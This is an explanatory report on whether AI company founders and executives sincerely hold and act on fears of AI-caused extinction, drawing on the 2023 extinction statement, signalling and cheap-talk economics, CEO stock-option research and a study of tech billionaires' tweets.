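# Do technology leaders act on concern for future generations? The evidence on AI founders' attitudes to existential risk

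## The question and the people it concerns

The artificial intelligence (AI) industry is unusual in that several heads of its leading companies have said publicly that their own product could wipe out humanity. Academics, pollsters, journalists and lawyers have tried to find out whether these leaders mean it, and whether they act on it in their lives and businesses.

In *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses*, an August 2025 interview in The Irish Times, the journalist Karen Hao discussed the energy and water that AI data centres consume. Hao wrote *Empire of AI*, a book about OpenAI and its co-founder Sam Altman. Her interviewer wondered why the bosses were not more worried, since surely they cared about the future of their children and grandchildren.

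The interviewer was thinking of flowers, polar bears and clean water. Hao replied with a claim about how many technology leaders choose to have children, then described people who would be content for a superior machine intelligence to replace humans altogether. In a few sentences the conversation had covered pollution, the end of the world and the merits of humanity's successors, which are very different subjects.

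### Existential risk, p(doom) and longtermism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Mass unemployment or a terrible war would not normally count, because humanity could recover from either. The second part of the definition matters for AI because one outcome that worries researchers is that people survive but permanently lose control over what happens to them.

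P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. A typical wording comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Respondents chose a range for the probability that AI would bring about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its question is adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, with an added instruction to assume that AI development goes ahead largely unimpeded.

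That instruction can change the answer a lot. Suppose someone thinks the probability of catastrophe is 20% if nobody intervenes and 2% if governments do, and considers the two cases equally likely. They should answer 20% to the Harvard question, but 11% if asked simply how likely a catastrophe is. Time limits also matter. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His figure covers only ten years and excludes disempowerment, so his p(doom) in the Harvard sense could be considerably higher. People's estimates are comparable only if they answer the same question, and interviewees usually answer different ones.

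Longtermism is the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its supporters believe that future people matter as much as people alive today, and that there could be vastly more of them. If future people would outnumber the living by a thousand to one, the loss from extinction would be far greater than the eight billion or so lives it ended directly, and even a small reduction in its probability could do more good than most other good works. Critics dispute, among other things, whether never coming into existence is a loss to anyone.

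People can worry about extinction without being longtermists, though, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough. So a company leader who expresses fear of extinction may not have any particular view about the far future.

### Three meanings of concern for future generations

"Concern for future generations" can mean care for one's own descendants, for the survival of humanity, or for whatever minds come later, human or not. A person can have one of these concerns without the others, and the evidence for each differs.

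The Irish Times interviewer asked about care for one's own descendants. A rich parent who expects a catastrophe can act on that care privately, by buying remote land, building a shelter or leaving the children a great deal of money. None of this makes the catastrophe less likely for other people's children. A leader might therefore be a devoted parent and still take large risks with everybody else.

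Care for humanity's survival is impartial, and a person without children can feel it as strongly as a parent. It would probably show in different ways, such as a leader's support for rules that bind their own company or willingness to delay a product.

Concern for whatever minds come later, human or not, is the least familiar of these attitudes. Hao told The Irish Times that some people in "more extreme parts of the community" imagine a utopia in which all humans eventually go away and a superior intelligence replaces them. She compared this to an intense form of utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should do as much good as possible. On this view, if machines could be more moral than people, the world would be better once machines had replaced them. Someone who thinks this way can sincerely care about the future and still find human extinction acceptable. Hao named nobody, so her remark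 is evidence that the attitude exists around the industry but little evidence of who holds it.

The attitude also complicates the definition of existential risk. Some philosophers define the term by reference to intelligent life that began on Earth, while others refer to humanity. Under the broader definition, a future with flourishing machines and no people might not count as a catastrophe. The narrower definition, in which the loss is humanity's, matches the wording that most survey respondents answered and most signatories of public warnings signed.

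### Who the leaders are

In this report, an AI company leader is a founder or top executive of a company that develops AI. Most of the leaders whose attitudes researchers and journalists have examined are from eight companies, counting Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind separately.

| Company | Leader | Role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT | Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive |
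| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | Co-founder and top executive |
| Anthropic, maker of the Claude models | Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory | Demis Hassabis | Co-founder and chief executive |
| Google, owner of Google DeepMind | Sundar Pichai | Hired chief executive |
| xAI, maker of the Grok models | Elon Musk | Founder and head |
| Meta, owner of Facebook and developer of its own AI models | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder and chief executive |
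| Microsoft, software company and developer of AI products | Satya Nadella | Hired chief executive |
| Nvidia, maker of the chips on which most large AI models run | Jensen Huang | Co-founder; chief executive until November 2026 |
| Nvidia | Colette Kress | Hired executive; interim chief since November 2026 |

NVIDIA announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned that day as president, chief executive and board member. He had been there for 33 years, and Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In*). Altman, Brockman and Amodei were still in their posts at the end of that month, when The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* covered their latest calls to rein in advanced AI. Anthropic had become a public company two weeks earlier. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* describes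 Hassabis as still running Google DeepMind. Musk's title at xAI comes from a source a year older, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and its report assesses how openly each company discusses extreme dangers.

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The standard examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nvidia, by contrast, makes its money mainly by supplying such companies. Its leaders profit from the whole industry's growth, so their views matter too.

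Founders, hired executives, employees and researchers have different relationships to the risk. Founders chose to start their companies, some after saying that the technology might be lethal, and that choice needs explaining. Nadella and Pichai took over large businesses that other people had built. An employee who becomes frightened can resign. AI researchers know the technology well, but most have no say in what OpenAI or Google does.

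Reports often treat these people as one group. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger publicly backed him. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing by Anthropic, which was then weeks away from selling shares to the public. But the 10% was Hubinger's own estimate, and alongside it he said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) under control, which a marketing department would be unlikely to have him say. Whatever his motives, his statements are not a good guide to what Amodei privately thinks. Hao's answer in the Irish Times is similarly imprecise. Asked about bosses, she began with "many of them" and ended with the wider "community", so it is hard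 to tell whether she had any chief executive in mind.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The nearest thing to a collective position among these leaders is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published with a list of signatories on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had initially signed. The Center checked their identities by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

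Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed. So did many of the people around them:

- **OpenAI:** co-founders Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer.
- **Anthropic:** its president, Daniela Amodei, and co-founders Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown.
- **Google DeepMind:** co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim.
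- **xAI:** co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu.

The several hundred names that the Center for AI Safety displayed in October 2024 did not include Musk, Nadella, Pichai, Zuckerberg or Huang. The Center puts its best-known signatories near the top, so any of the five would be unlikely to appear further down the list.

Their absence does not show that they shared an opinion. Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute, and two months before the statement he signed a different open letter that asked for much more, a six-month pause in developing the largest models. At Microsoft, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed the statement, although Nadella did not. Bill Gates also signed, but he had left Microsoft's board three years earlier, so he is a founder but not one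 of the company's current leaders. At Google, a senior vice president, James Manyika, signed but the chief executive did not.

Meta is the clearest case of a company whose leadership did not sign, and the organisers said so in their press release. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said "we asked many Meta employees to sign" in a news story carried by the radio station Hit 96.7, *Top AI CEOs experts raise risk of extinction from AI*. At least two signed, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research and shared the Turing Award with two of the statement's most prominent signatories, did not, and he has dismissed fears of AI extinction in harsher terms than "nonsense". A lack of invitations probably doesn't explain Meta's absence, though it might explain the absence of Nadella, Pichai and Huang.

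Signing the statement committed people to very little. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the signatories had not specified what the dangers were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. Hendrycks intended this. He told Roose that the Center wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. As a result, a person who puts p(doom) at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% could both sign honestly, without promising to do anything differently.

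In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard researchers asked people how likely they thought catastrophe was and, in a separate question, how far they agreed with the 2023 statement. Agreement that extinction risk deserves priority is a judgement about what governments and companies should attend to, so it does not show how likely a person thinks extinction is.

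Hendrycks also described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had until then voiced their worries only in private. If he was right, some signatories held the belief before they could gain publicity from it. That would count against the hype hypothesis, the claim that AI leaders warn of extinction to promote their products or to shape regulation in their favour. But Hendrycks was describing the success of a statement he had organised, and he did not say which leaders had told him what.

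### What there is to go on

The obvious way to learn more would be to ask the founders directly, with no audience for them to please, but as of late 2026 nobody appears to have published such a survey of frontier AI company founders on existential risk. Existing surveys cover other people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about their beliefs and their familiarity with safety research. A team at University College London approached more than 4,000 AI researchers about the existential threat of AI, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from the replies that on the whole they are not concerned about it. Either result could be accurate for researchers but wrong for the few people who run the companies.

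Founders would also be hard to survey anonymously. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have only a few dozen founders between them, so detailed results could reveal who gave which answers. An executive whose lawyers expect the answers to leak will answer as if speaking in public.

So the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Academics have studied the political and moral views of technology founders more broadly, and pollsters have asked the public and various kinds of expert about extinction. The leaders have also said a great deal in interviews, essays and testimony. Other evidence comes from their private lives, such as whether they have children and what they do with their money, and from papers that OpenAI's founders wrote for themselves or each other and later had to disclose in court. Companies have also sometimes held back their own work, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when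 Amodei said it would put off training a new model by at least six weeks.

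## What a statement or a choice can show about a belief

A choice depends on what a person believes, what they value and what options they think they have, so the choice alone doesn't establish what they believe. Someone who leaves home without an umbrella may expect a dry day, but they may also expect rain and not mind getting wet, or they may not own an umbrella.

Economists call a preference inferred from someone's choices a revealed preference. The inference is safe only when they know, or can reasonably assume, what the person believed and what else the person could have done. With AI company leaders, the belief itself is in question.

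### Three founders who make the same choice

Three hypothetical founders, Ada, Ben and Clara, each start a company to build the most capable AI they can. The numbers given for them are also invented.

Ada thinks there is no risk of extinction. She expects to make a useful product and a lot of money, and sees no conflict between the two.

Ben thinks the risk is 20% if he stays out, because other companies will build the technology anyway. He thinks joining the race would lower it to 18%, because he would be more careful than his rivals and might shame them into being careful too. With eight billion people alive, that two-point reduction would save an expected 160 million lives, not counting future generations, so on Ben's figures staying out would be the irresponsible choice.

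Clara also starts from a risk of 20%, but she thinks one more competitor will make everybody hurry and raise it to 21%. In expectation, her company causes 80 million deaths. She goes ahead because her own chance of dying rises by only one percentage point, and she will be extremely rich if the world survives.

Ben and Clara could both sincerely sign the same warning, because they agree about how dangerous AI is. They differ in what they care about and in how they think their own entry into the field affects the danger. Knowing that someone founded an AI company therefore rules out very little. It mainly rules out a person who shares Clara's estimate of the effect of entering but puts humanity first, since that person would not have founded one.

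Their later behaviour is more useful.

| Later event | Ada | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A journalist asks whether AI could be dangerous | Says no, unless a warning would help sales | Says yes | Says yes, if it costs her nothing |
| Someone offers a place in a private shelter | Declines | May accept | May accept |
| A government proposes an expensive safety rule for every company | Opposes it as pointless | Supports it if he thinks it would work | Weighs her profits against her own safety |
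| Safety work would use a tenth of the company's computers, and no outsider would ever know | Declines | Pays for it | Declines, unless it protects her enough |
| Good evidence emerges that the company is speeding up the race | Carries on | Slows down or leaves | Carries on |

The shelter helps to distinguish Ada from the other two, but not Ben from Clara, since both expect danger. To distinguish Ben from Clara, an observer needs a case in which humanity's interest conflicts with the founder's own. Unseen safety work is a good one, although outsiders rarely hear about it. The government rule is an imperfect test. Clara wants to live, so she might support a rule that made her much safer and required little sacrifice from her. Ben might oppose a rule that bound only his own country if he thought it would let somebody less careful take the lead.

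### "If we do not build it, others will"

Ben's case depends on an argument common among people who build AI while worrying about it. Elon Musk gave a version of it in June 2025, when he said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes these remarks. It is an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors campaign against building superintelligence.

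Musk made a weaker claim than Ben, who says that his joining makes the outcome better. Musk said only that the technology would arrive with or without him. If the risk is 20% whether or not someone joins, any private benefit, including curiosity, is enough to justify joining. Musk added that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it were not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He was saying what he wants, and someone with almost any p(doom) could say the same.

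Ben's stronger version works only if other companies will build the technology anyway and his arrival doesn't speed them up much. His AI must also be safer than whatever it displaces, and he must have no better use for his money and influence, such as campaigning for limits on everyone. Suppose Ben gets to 18% by assuming that his caution removes three percentage points of risk and the extra competition adds one. If the competition actually adds four, the total is 21%, and he is doing as much damage as Clara without knowing it.

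The argument also has a problem when many people use it at once. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an OpenAI researcher who sees the danger. If the researcher leaves, OpenAI carries on, and if OpenAI closes, Google carries on. Each person can be right that quitting would change little, yet the race continues because they all stay. The campaigners think this explains some of the behaviour at AI companies but not most of it. They give more weight to optimism, getting used to risk and self-deception.

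### How much evidence should change an opinion

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

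The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a reader might start out 50% confident that a particular founder believes AI could cause extinction. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose the founder expresses concern in an interview. A founder who holds the belief might do this with probability 0.40, and one who doesn't might do it with probability 0.35, because concern sounds responsible. The ratio is 0.40/0.35, or about 1.14. The odds that the founder holds the belief therefore rise from 1 to 1.14, and the probability rises from 50% to about 53%.

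Suppose the founder does something expensive that makes little sense without the belief. Perhaps 30% of believers would do it and 5% of non-believers. Believers are then six times as likely to do it, so if the odds that the founder holds the belief were even before, they become 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

The costly act is much better evidence of belief than the interview, even though believers are less likely to perform it (0.30 against 0.40), because non-believers rarely do. If a founder never performs the act, that is only weak evidence against belief. Since 70% of believers and 95% of non-believers don't perform it, its absence lowers the probability that a founder is a believer only from 50% to about 42%.

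In principle, about 14 interviews of the kind above would provide as much evidence as one act that required a sacrifice, if the interviews were independent. But a founder who repeats a rehearsed answer to 14 journalists has provided much closer to one piece of evidence than 14.

The result also depends on the reader's starting point. With a ratio of 6, a reader who begins at 10% should end at 40%, and one who begins at 50% should end at 86%. Finding the ratio is a harder problem, because nobody has a sample of AI founders whose true beliefs are known. Figures like the 5% above therefore have to come from judgement about how people behave.

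### Why talk is cheap but not worthless

Economists call a message cheap talk when the listener cannot verify it and the speaker suffers no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes this as one end of a continuum. At the other end, the listener can verify the information, so the speaker can withhold the truth but cannot lie about it.

Cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and listener want similar things. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a speaker who has the same interests as the listener can reveal everything and be believed, but the listener learns nothing useful if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

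*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker and a listener whose interests partly align. The speaker knows something the listener doesn't and sends a report, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer the two sides' preferences, the more informative the reports can be.

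An invented case shows why precise claims fail. An AI company leader knows how dangerous the technology is on a scale from 0 to 100. A government official thinks every score is equally likely, and will respond to the average of the scores that the leader's message doesn't rule out. The leader wants the official to respond as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is, perhaps because alarm makes the product sound powerful, as the hype hypothesis holds. Both think a response that is too strong is as bad as one that is too weak by the same amount.

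If the official believed exact numbers, a leader who knew the score was 30 would say 40. The official can foresee this and so cannot trust exact numbers. The leader can credibly convey only whether the score is below or above 30. After "below", the official responds as if it were 15, and after "above", as if it were 65. A leader whose true score is exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is halfway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either message. A leader with a lower score prefers to say "below", and one with a higher score prefers to say "above", so both messages are honest. But if the leader wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the official could learn nothing from any message.

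Real leaders speak to several audiences and may want them to believe different things. A chief executive might want customers to think that AI is very powerful and regulators to think that it is under control. A warning deserves more weight when it goes against what the speaker would want that audience to think, and a message to a co-founder who shares the speaker's aims deserves more weight than a press release. Public statements can also harm the speaker by frightening investors or staff. The model assumes that statements have no such consequences, which is close to true of interviews.

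### What makes a signal costly

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. Anyone can claim to be able, so the employer looks at something applicants have to pay for, such as education.

In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without studying. A more productive worker who studies ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. So only the more productive workers study, and the employer is right to treat education as a sign of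 ability, even though it makes nobody more productive in this example. Any threshold between 1 and 2 has the same effect.

The example works only because education costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same decision and the employer would learn nothing. An act, however costly, is therefore good evidence of a belief only if it is less worthwhile for people who lack that belief.

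Suppose a founder worth $10 billion gives $10 million, a thousandth of that wealth, to research on preventing AI catastrophes. The gift earns some goodwill whatever the founder believes, and a founder who believes in the danger also expects it to make the world slightly safer. How much the gift shows about belief depends on whether someone who thought the danger imaginary would have given $10 million for the goodwill alone, as many billionaires might.

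Spence also notes in passing that people who acquire an education need not think of themselves as signalling, so an act can be evidence even if the person never meant it to impress anyone. He also mentions that education can bring other returns, including enjoyment. Similarly, a remote house stocked with food may be a refuge from the apocalypse or a holiday home.

In Spence's model, an employer learns how productive people are after hiring them and can then correct a mistaken view of what education shows. But outside observers who misjudge what an AI founder's donation meant may never learn of their mistake.

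CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, defines a credible signal as a pledge or commitment whose maker would suffer political, reputational or financial harm for backing down. By that definition, the credibility of a promise to pause work on AI depends on how severe the penalty is for breaking it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the further problems of how easily a company can send a signal without taking the action behind it, and how incentives change a signal's meaning over time. For instance, if having a large safety team helps companies to recruit, cynical companies will set up large safety teams too, and the likelihood ratio will move towards 1.

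### Between sincere and cynical

A leader who voices concern about extinction may be sincere or may be lying, but another possible explanation is motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. People who do this accept weak evidence for the conclusion and look for flaws in the evidence against it, often without noticing. They sincerely hold the resulting belief, but would probably not hold it if it were inconvenient.

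Ben could easily be deceiving himself. His figure of 18% is only three percentage points below Clara's 21%, and nobody can measure the quantity in question. A founder who badly wants to build AI, and would be ashamed to reason like Clara, has a strong incentive to arrive at Ben's figure. He would believe it, so he would defend it under oath and his diary would match his speeches. Private papers are good evidence against deliberate lying, but they cannot rule out self-deception.

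*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. In the 1960s, people used his findings to argue before the US Congress that smoking might not cause lung cancer, since a gene could produce both the cancer and the taste for tobacco. Fisher smoked, and he would have had a strong reason to stop if he had privately thought cigarettes were deadly. His smoking is therefore some evidence that he believed his own argument, though not much, because nicotine is addictive.

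The campaigners also distinguish what people say in public, what they tell themselves, and what they actually expect to happen to them, which can all differ. Someone may find an argument for extinction persuasive and still make plans for retirement. People also get used to danger. The campaigners cite research by Hyman and Silver on anaesthesia, where from the 1950s between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died. The rate stayed there for more than two decades, at over a hundred times its later level, although doctors studied the problem extensively. Hyman and Silver suggest that anaesthetists had grown accustomed to it. If they are right, people can know the figures well and still not treat a danger as an emergency.

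All this is plausible, but it is weak evidence about any particular AI company leader. The campaigners say they spoke to many of the people now running the leading laboratories before those people started, yet they present their account of the psychology as a guess. Self-deception is also a suspiciously flexible explanation, because it can fit a founder who warns, one who reassures and one who does both. It needs a test, such as whether a person's reasons change while their conclusion stays the same.

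The campaigners apply something like this test to the claim that if American companies hold back, China will build dangerous AI first. They point out that people did not give this reason when OpenAI began, and add that anyone who truly feared both outcomes would at least have suggested an international treaty. The first point is suggestive, but competition with China looked very different in 2015, so the reasons may have changed because the world did. The second point is weaker now than when they made it in 2025, because by November 2026 Altman, Brockman and Amodei were all calling publicly for limits on advanced AI. Ben would do the same, but so might a founder who expected the calls to fail.

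### Reading executives' beliefs from their stock options

Economists have tried for two decades to infer what chief executives believe from what they do with their own money. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004), Malmendier and Tate studied 477 large US companies between 1980 and 1994 to identify executives who overestimated how well their companies would do.

Their method uses stock options, which give an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, typically for ten years. If the fixed price is $100 and the shares trade at $140, the executive can exercise an option, sell the share at once and keep $40. Waiting might bring more. But a chief executive's salary, reputation and savings already depend on one company, the executive cannot sell the options to anyone else, and the company forbids betting against its shares. A cautious executive should therefore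 usually exercise the options well before they expire and invest the money elsewhere.

Malmendier and Tate call an executive who instead holds an option into its final year a "Longholder". Their later version of the measure counts an option only if the shares were worth at least 40% more than the fixed price at the start of that year. In the original data, 85 of 661 chief executives were Longholders. The shares covered by their long-held options were typically worth about three and a half times the fixed price, so these executives had passed up large and certain profits.

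If Longholders were overconfident, they should have thought the stock market undervalued their companies. They would then dislike raising money by selling new shares, and would invest heavily when the company had spare cash but hold back when it didn't. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern. In one set of estimates, companies with Longholder chief executives invested between 13 and 24 cents more than others for each extra dollar of cash flow. The effect was strongest at companies that depended on selling shares to raise money. In *Who makes acquisitions?* (2008), they found that the odds of buying another company were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. Investors also liked these deals less. The buyer's shares fell by 0.9% on the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other buyers.

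The size of the investment effect has varied. In *Behavioral CEOs* (2015), Malmendier and Tate repeated the analysis on data from 1997 to 2012 and found extra investment of only one or two cents per dollar across all companies. They also built the Longholder measure separately from two newer databases. The two versions should have identified the same people, and each classed about 40% of chief executives as overconfident, but the correlation between them was only 0.56.

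An executive could have other reasons for keeping an option, and Malmendier and Tate went through the main ones:

- **Inside information:** the executives may have known that the shares would rise. If so, waiting should have paid. But those who kept options that they should have exercised by the fifth year did better than they would have done in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, only about 46% of the time.
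- **Signalling:** they may have held on to reassure investors. That should have made outside money easier to raise, and investment less dependent on cash.
- **Appetite for risk:** bolder executives should be readier to borrow, which would again make cash matter less.
- **Tax:** waiting postpones a tax bill, but that would not explain the pattern of company investment.
- **Procrastination:** more than 68% of the Longholders had made other transactions in their own portfolios in the two years before the option's last year.

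Other economists have since checked the measure. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) adds that executives may also hold options because their board forbids them to exercise, or because they have hedged the risk in some other way. The paper compares the measure with four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had held with 67 people who later ran public companies. The Longholders had scored lower on listening, analytical skill and openness to criticism, which fits the psychological research on overconfidence. But there were only nine Longholders, and the interviewers had not rated overconfidence itself. Bayat, in *Does CEOs' Holding of Vested Options Measure Overconfidence?*, rejects the overconfidence reading altogether. That paper traces chief executives as they moved between companies and finds that company and market conditions considerably influenced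 whether they held their options.

Malmendier and Tate studied hundreds of executives who faced similar choices repeatedly. They could calculate what a cautious person would do and check the executives' judgment against later share prices. Researchers who study AI founders have only a few dozen people making one-off decisions, with no agreed benchmark for how a frightened person behaves and no outcome to check against while humanity survives. Applying the stock-option measure directly to these founders could also mislead, because it measures belief in the company. A founder could expect a 20% chance of extinction and still keep every share, believing the shares will be worth a fortune in the other 80% of cases.

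## Two academic studies of technology founders' views

Researchers can use stock options to judge how a chief executive rates one company, but to learn what technology founders think about society or the future, they have to ask the founders or read what they have written. Two academic teams did this on a fairly large scale between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Both studied the technology industry in general, so leaders of AI companies are at most a small part of either sample.

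### One interview from a hundred requests

In *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) studied how the richest people in technology see the world. Their sample was the 100 people on a Forbes list from August 2017, which covered founders, executives and investors in industries from chips to online gambling but left out heirs and former spouses. Together the 100 owned $1.081 trillion. Ninety-four were men, half were American and 17 were Chinese.

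The team asked all 100 people for a face-to-face interview and one agreed, according to both the news site Research Career and the paper itself. The researchers therefore turned to material that these people had already published or that others had published for them.

| Source | People on the list | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 30 with verified English-language accounts, who supplied 49,790 tweets | The same number of tweets from a random sample of US users |
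| Letters to the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise at least half their wealth to charity | 17 | Letters from signatories who made their money elsewhere |
| Mission statements on the websites of charitable foundations | 60 | One another, by the founder's age |

The data leave out anyone who doesn't tweet, hasn't signed the pledge and has no foundation. Most of the older people who had made their money in hardware didn't use Twitter, and China blocks it. The 30 who tweeted supplied an average of about 1,660 tweets each, but the team took as many as it could get from every account, so the billionaires who tweeted most count for more. Research Career opened its report by saying that the top 100 "all" see the world in similar terms, but no one could learn that from these sources.

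### What a word count can miss

Nobody could read 100,000 tweets closely, so Brockmann and colleagues used a "bag-of-words" method, in which a computer counts the words in a text and ignores their order, grammar and context. Here are two invented tweets:

- AI could kill everyone, so we should not rush.
- AI could not kill everyone, so we should rush.

They contain exactly the same words, so to the computer they are the same tweet.

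The researchers counted a tweet as being about a theme if it used any word from a list of related words. Their sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative a text is, similarly used lists of emotional words. The lists for merit and democracy came from a thesaurus. The merit list included "deserve" and "earn", but also "plus", "rate", "account" and every word beginning with "great". The democracy list included "self-government", but also "popular" and every word beginning with "conferenc". The tweet "Great to see so many of you at our developer conference" would therefore count as being about both merit and democracy.

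The team found merit words in 4,633 of the billionaires' tweets (about 9%) and 2,267 of the ordinary users' tweets (about 5%), and concluded that the technology elite has a more meritocratic outlook than other people. But "great" was one of the two merit words the billionaires used most. Some of the gap must come from people calling things great, and the team doesn't report how much.

Brockmann and colleagues checked the result with a longer, ready-made list of words about achievement. The billionaires used 19,431 of these and the ordinary users 9,439, again about two to one, so the gap probably isn't due to one badly chosen list. It could still arise because people who run companies tweet about launches, sales and prizes, whatever they think about who deserves to be rich. Hilke Brockmann told Grossman, in *The tech elite have 1 crucial difference in their belief system*, that these people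 believe they earned their position through hard work and intelligence. She may well be right, but the word counts don't establish that they believe this.

### Better worlds and democracy

The second question was whether the technology elite has a mission to "make the world a better place". According to the paper's abstract, its members often promise this but do not differ from other extremely wealthy people in this respect. According to the discussion section, however, they were more likely than other Giving Pledge signatories to have an expansive and positive vision of philanthropy. The figures are consistent with both claims. The technology letters contained fewer positive words in total, but they were shorter, at 1,796 words on average against 2,422, and a higher proportion of their words were positive. They also used religious terms about half as often. With only 17 letters, the abstract's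 more cautious conclusion is safer.

One of the 17 came from Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote of making the world better "for future generations". This is the paper's only quotation on the subject, and it is weak evidence. Nearly every signatory promises to improve the world, so one who had never thought about the distant future might easily have written the same sentence.

The team also looked at tweets containing words about the future. Ordinary users connected these words with the current season, Jesus or the president. The billionaires connected them with technology companies and entrepreneurs, and their tone was more positive. The foundations' statements were also more positive for younger generations of founders. The average sentiment score was 0.7 for the hardware generation, 2.2 for the software generation and 3.7 for the internet generation, though the last group had only 11 members. These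 results don't show how far ahead anyone was looking or what they thought could go wrong.

The billionaires used words from the democracy list in 2.7% of their tweets, compared with 1.4% for ordinary users. The researchers then measured how strongly words about money, power and democracy tended to appear in the same tweets. A correlation of 1 would mean that two kinds of word rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

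| Pair of themes | Technology elite | Ordinary US users |
|---|---|---|
| Power and money | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Power and democracy | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Money and democracy | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Brockmann and colleagues took the 0.01 to mean that the elite denies a positive connection between money and democracy. They called this logically inconsistent because members of the elite connect money with power and power with democracy, and so should also connect money with democracy.

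This looks like a mistake. If two correlations are *a* and *b*, the third can lie anywhere between *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). For 0.21 and 0.11, the range is about −0.95 to 0.99, so a third correlation of 0.01 is consistent with them. It isn't a denial either, because people who never discuss money and democracy together would produce the same figure. The researchers say they don't know whether the pattern reflects a belief or a communications strategy.

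The paper's title comes from Marx's phrase for a social class with a shared outlook, and its last test was whether a computer could recognise such a class. The team's programs could tell a billionaire's tweet from an ordinary user's about 80% of the time. But the themes the team had thought important, such as merit, religion and democracy, explained only about 5% of the variation between the groups. The programs had also trained on tweets from the same 30 people whose other tweets they had to identify, so they may have relied on company names and each person's habits.

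### Sincerity, hypocrisy and publicists

The writer Anand Giridharadas has argued that rich people want to improve the world only as long as this doesn't threaten their own position. Brockmann and colleagues consider this view "too crude". They think the technology elite is devoted to its causes, often with missionary conviction, but fails to see that spending billions on public problems gives it power that voters never granted. They note that "state" and "government" are not among the 50 most common words in the foundations' statements, although education and research, which governments largely pay for, are near the top. They call this a kind of false consciousness. Ben, the imaginary founder, could be deceiving himself in a similar way.

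They may be right, but their case rests mostly on other people's research, including Steven Shapin's ethnographic work among technology entrepreneurs, and on these people's donations. The word counts add little evidence of sincerity, because insincere donors would also put a warm mission statement on their foundation's website.

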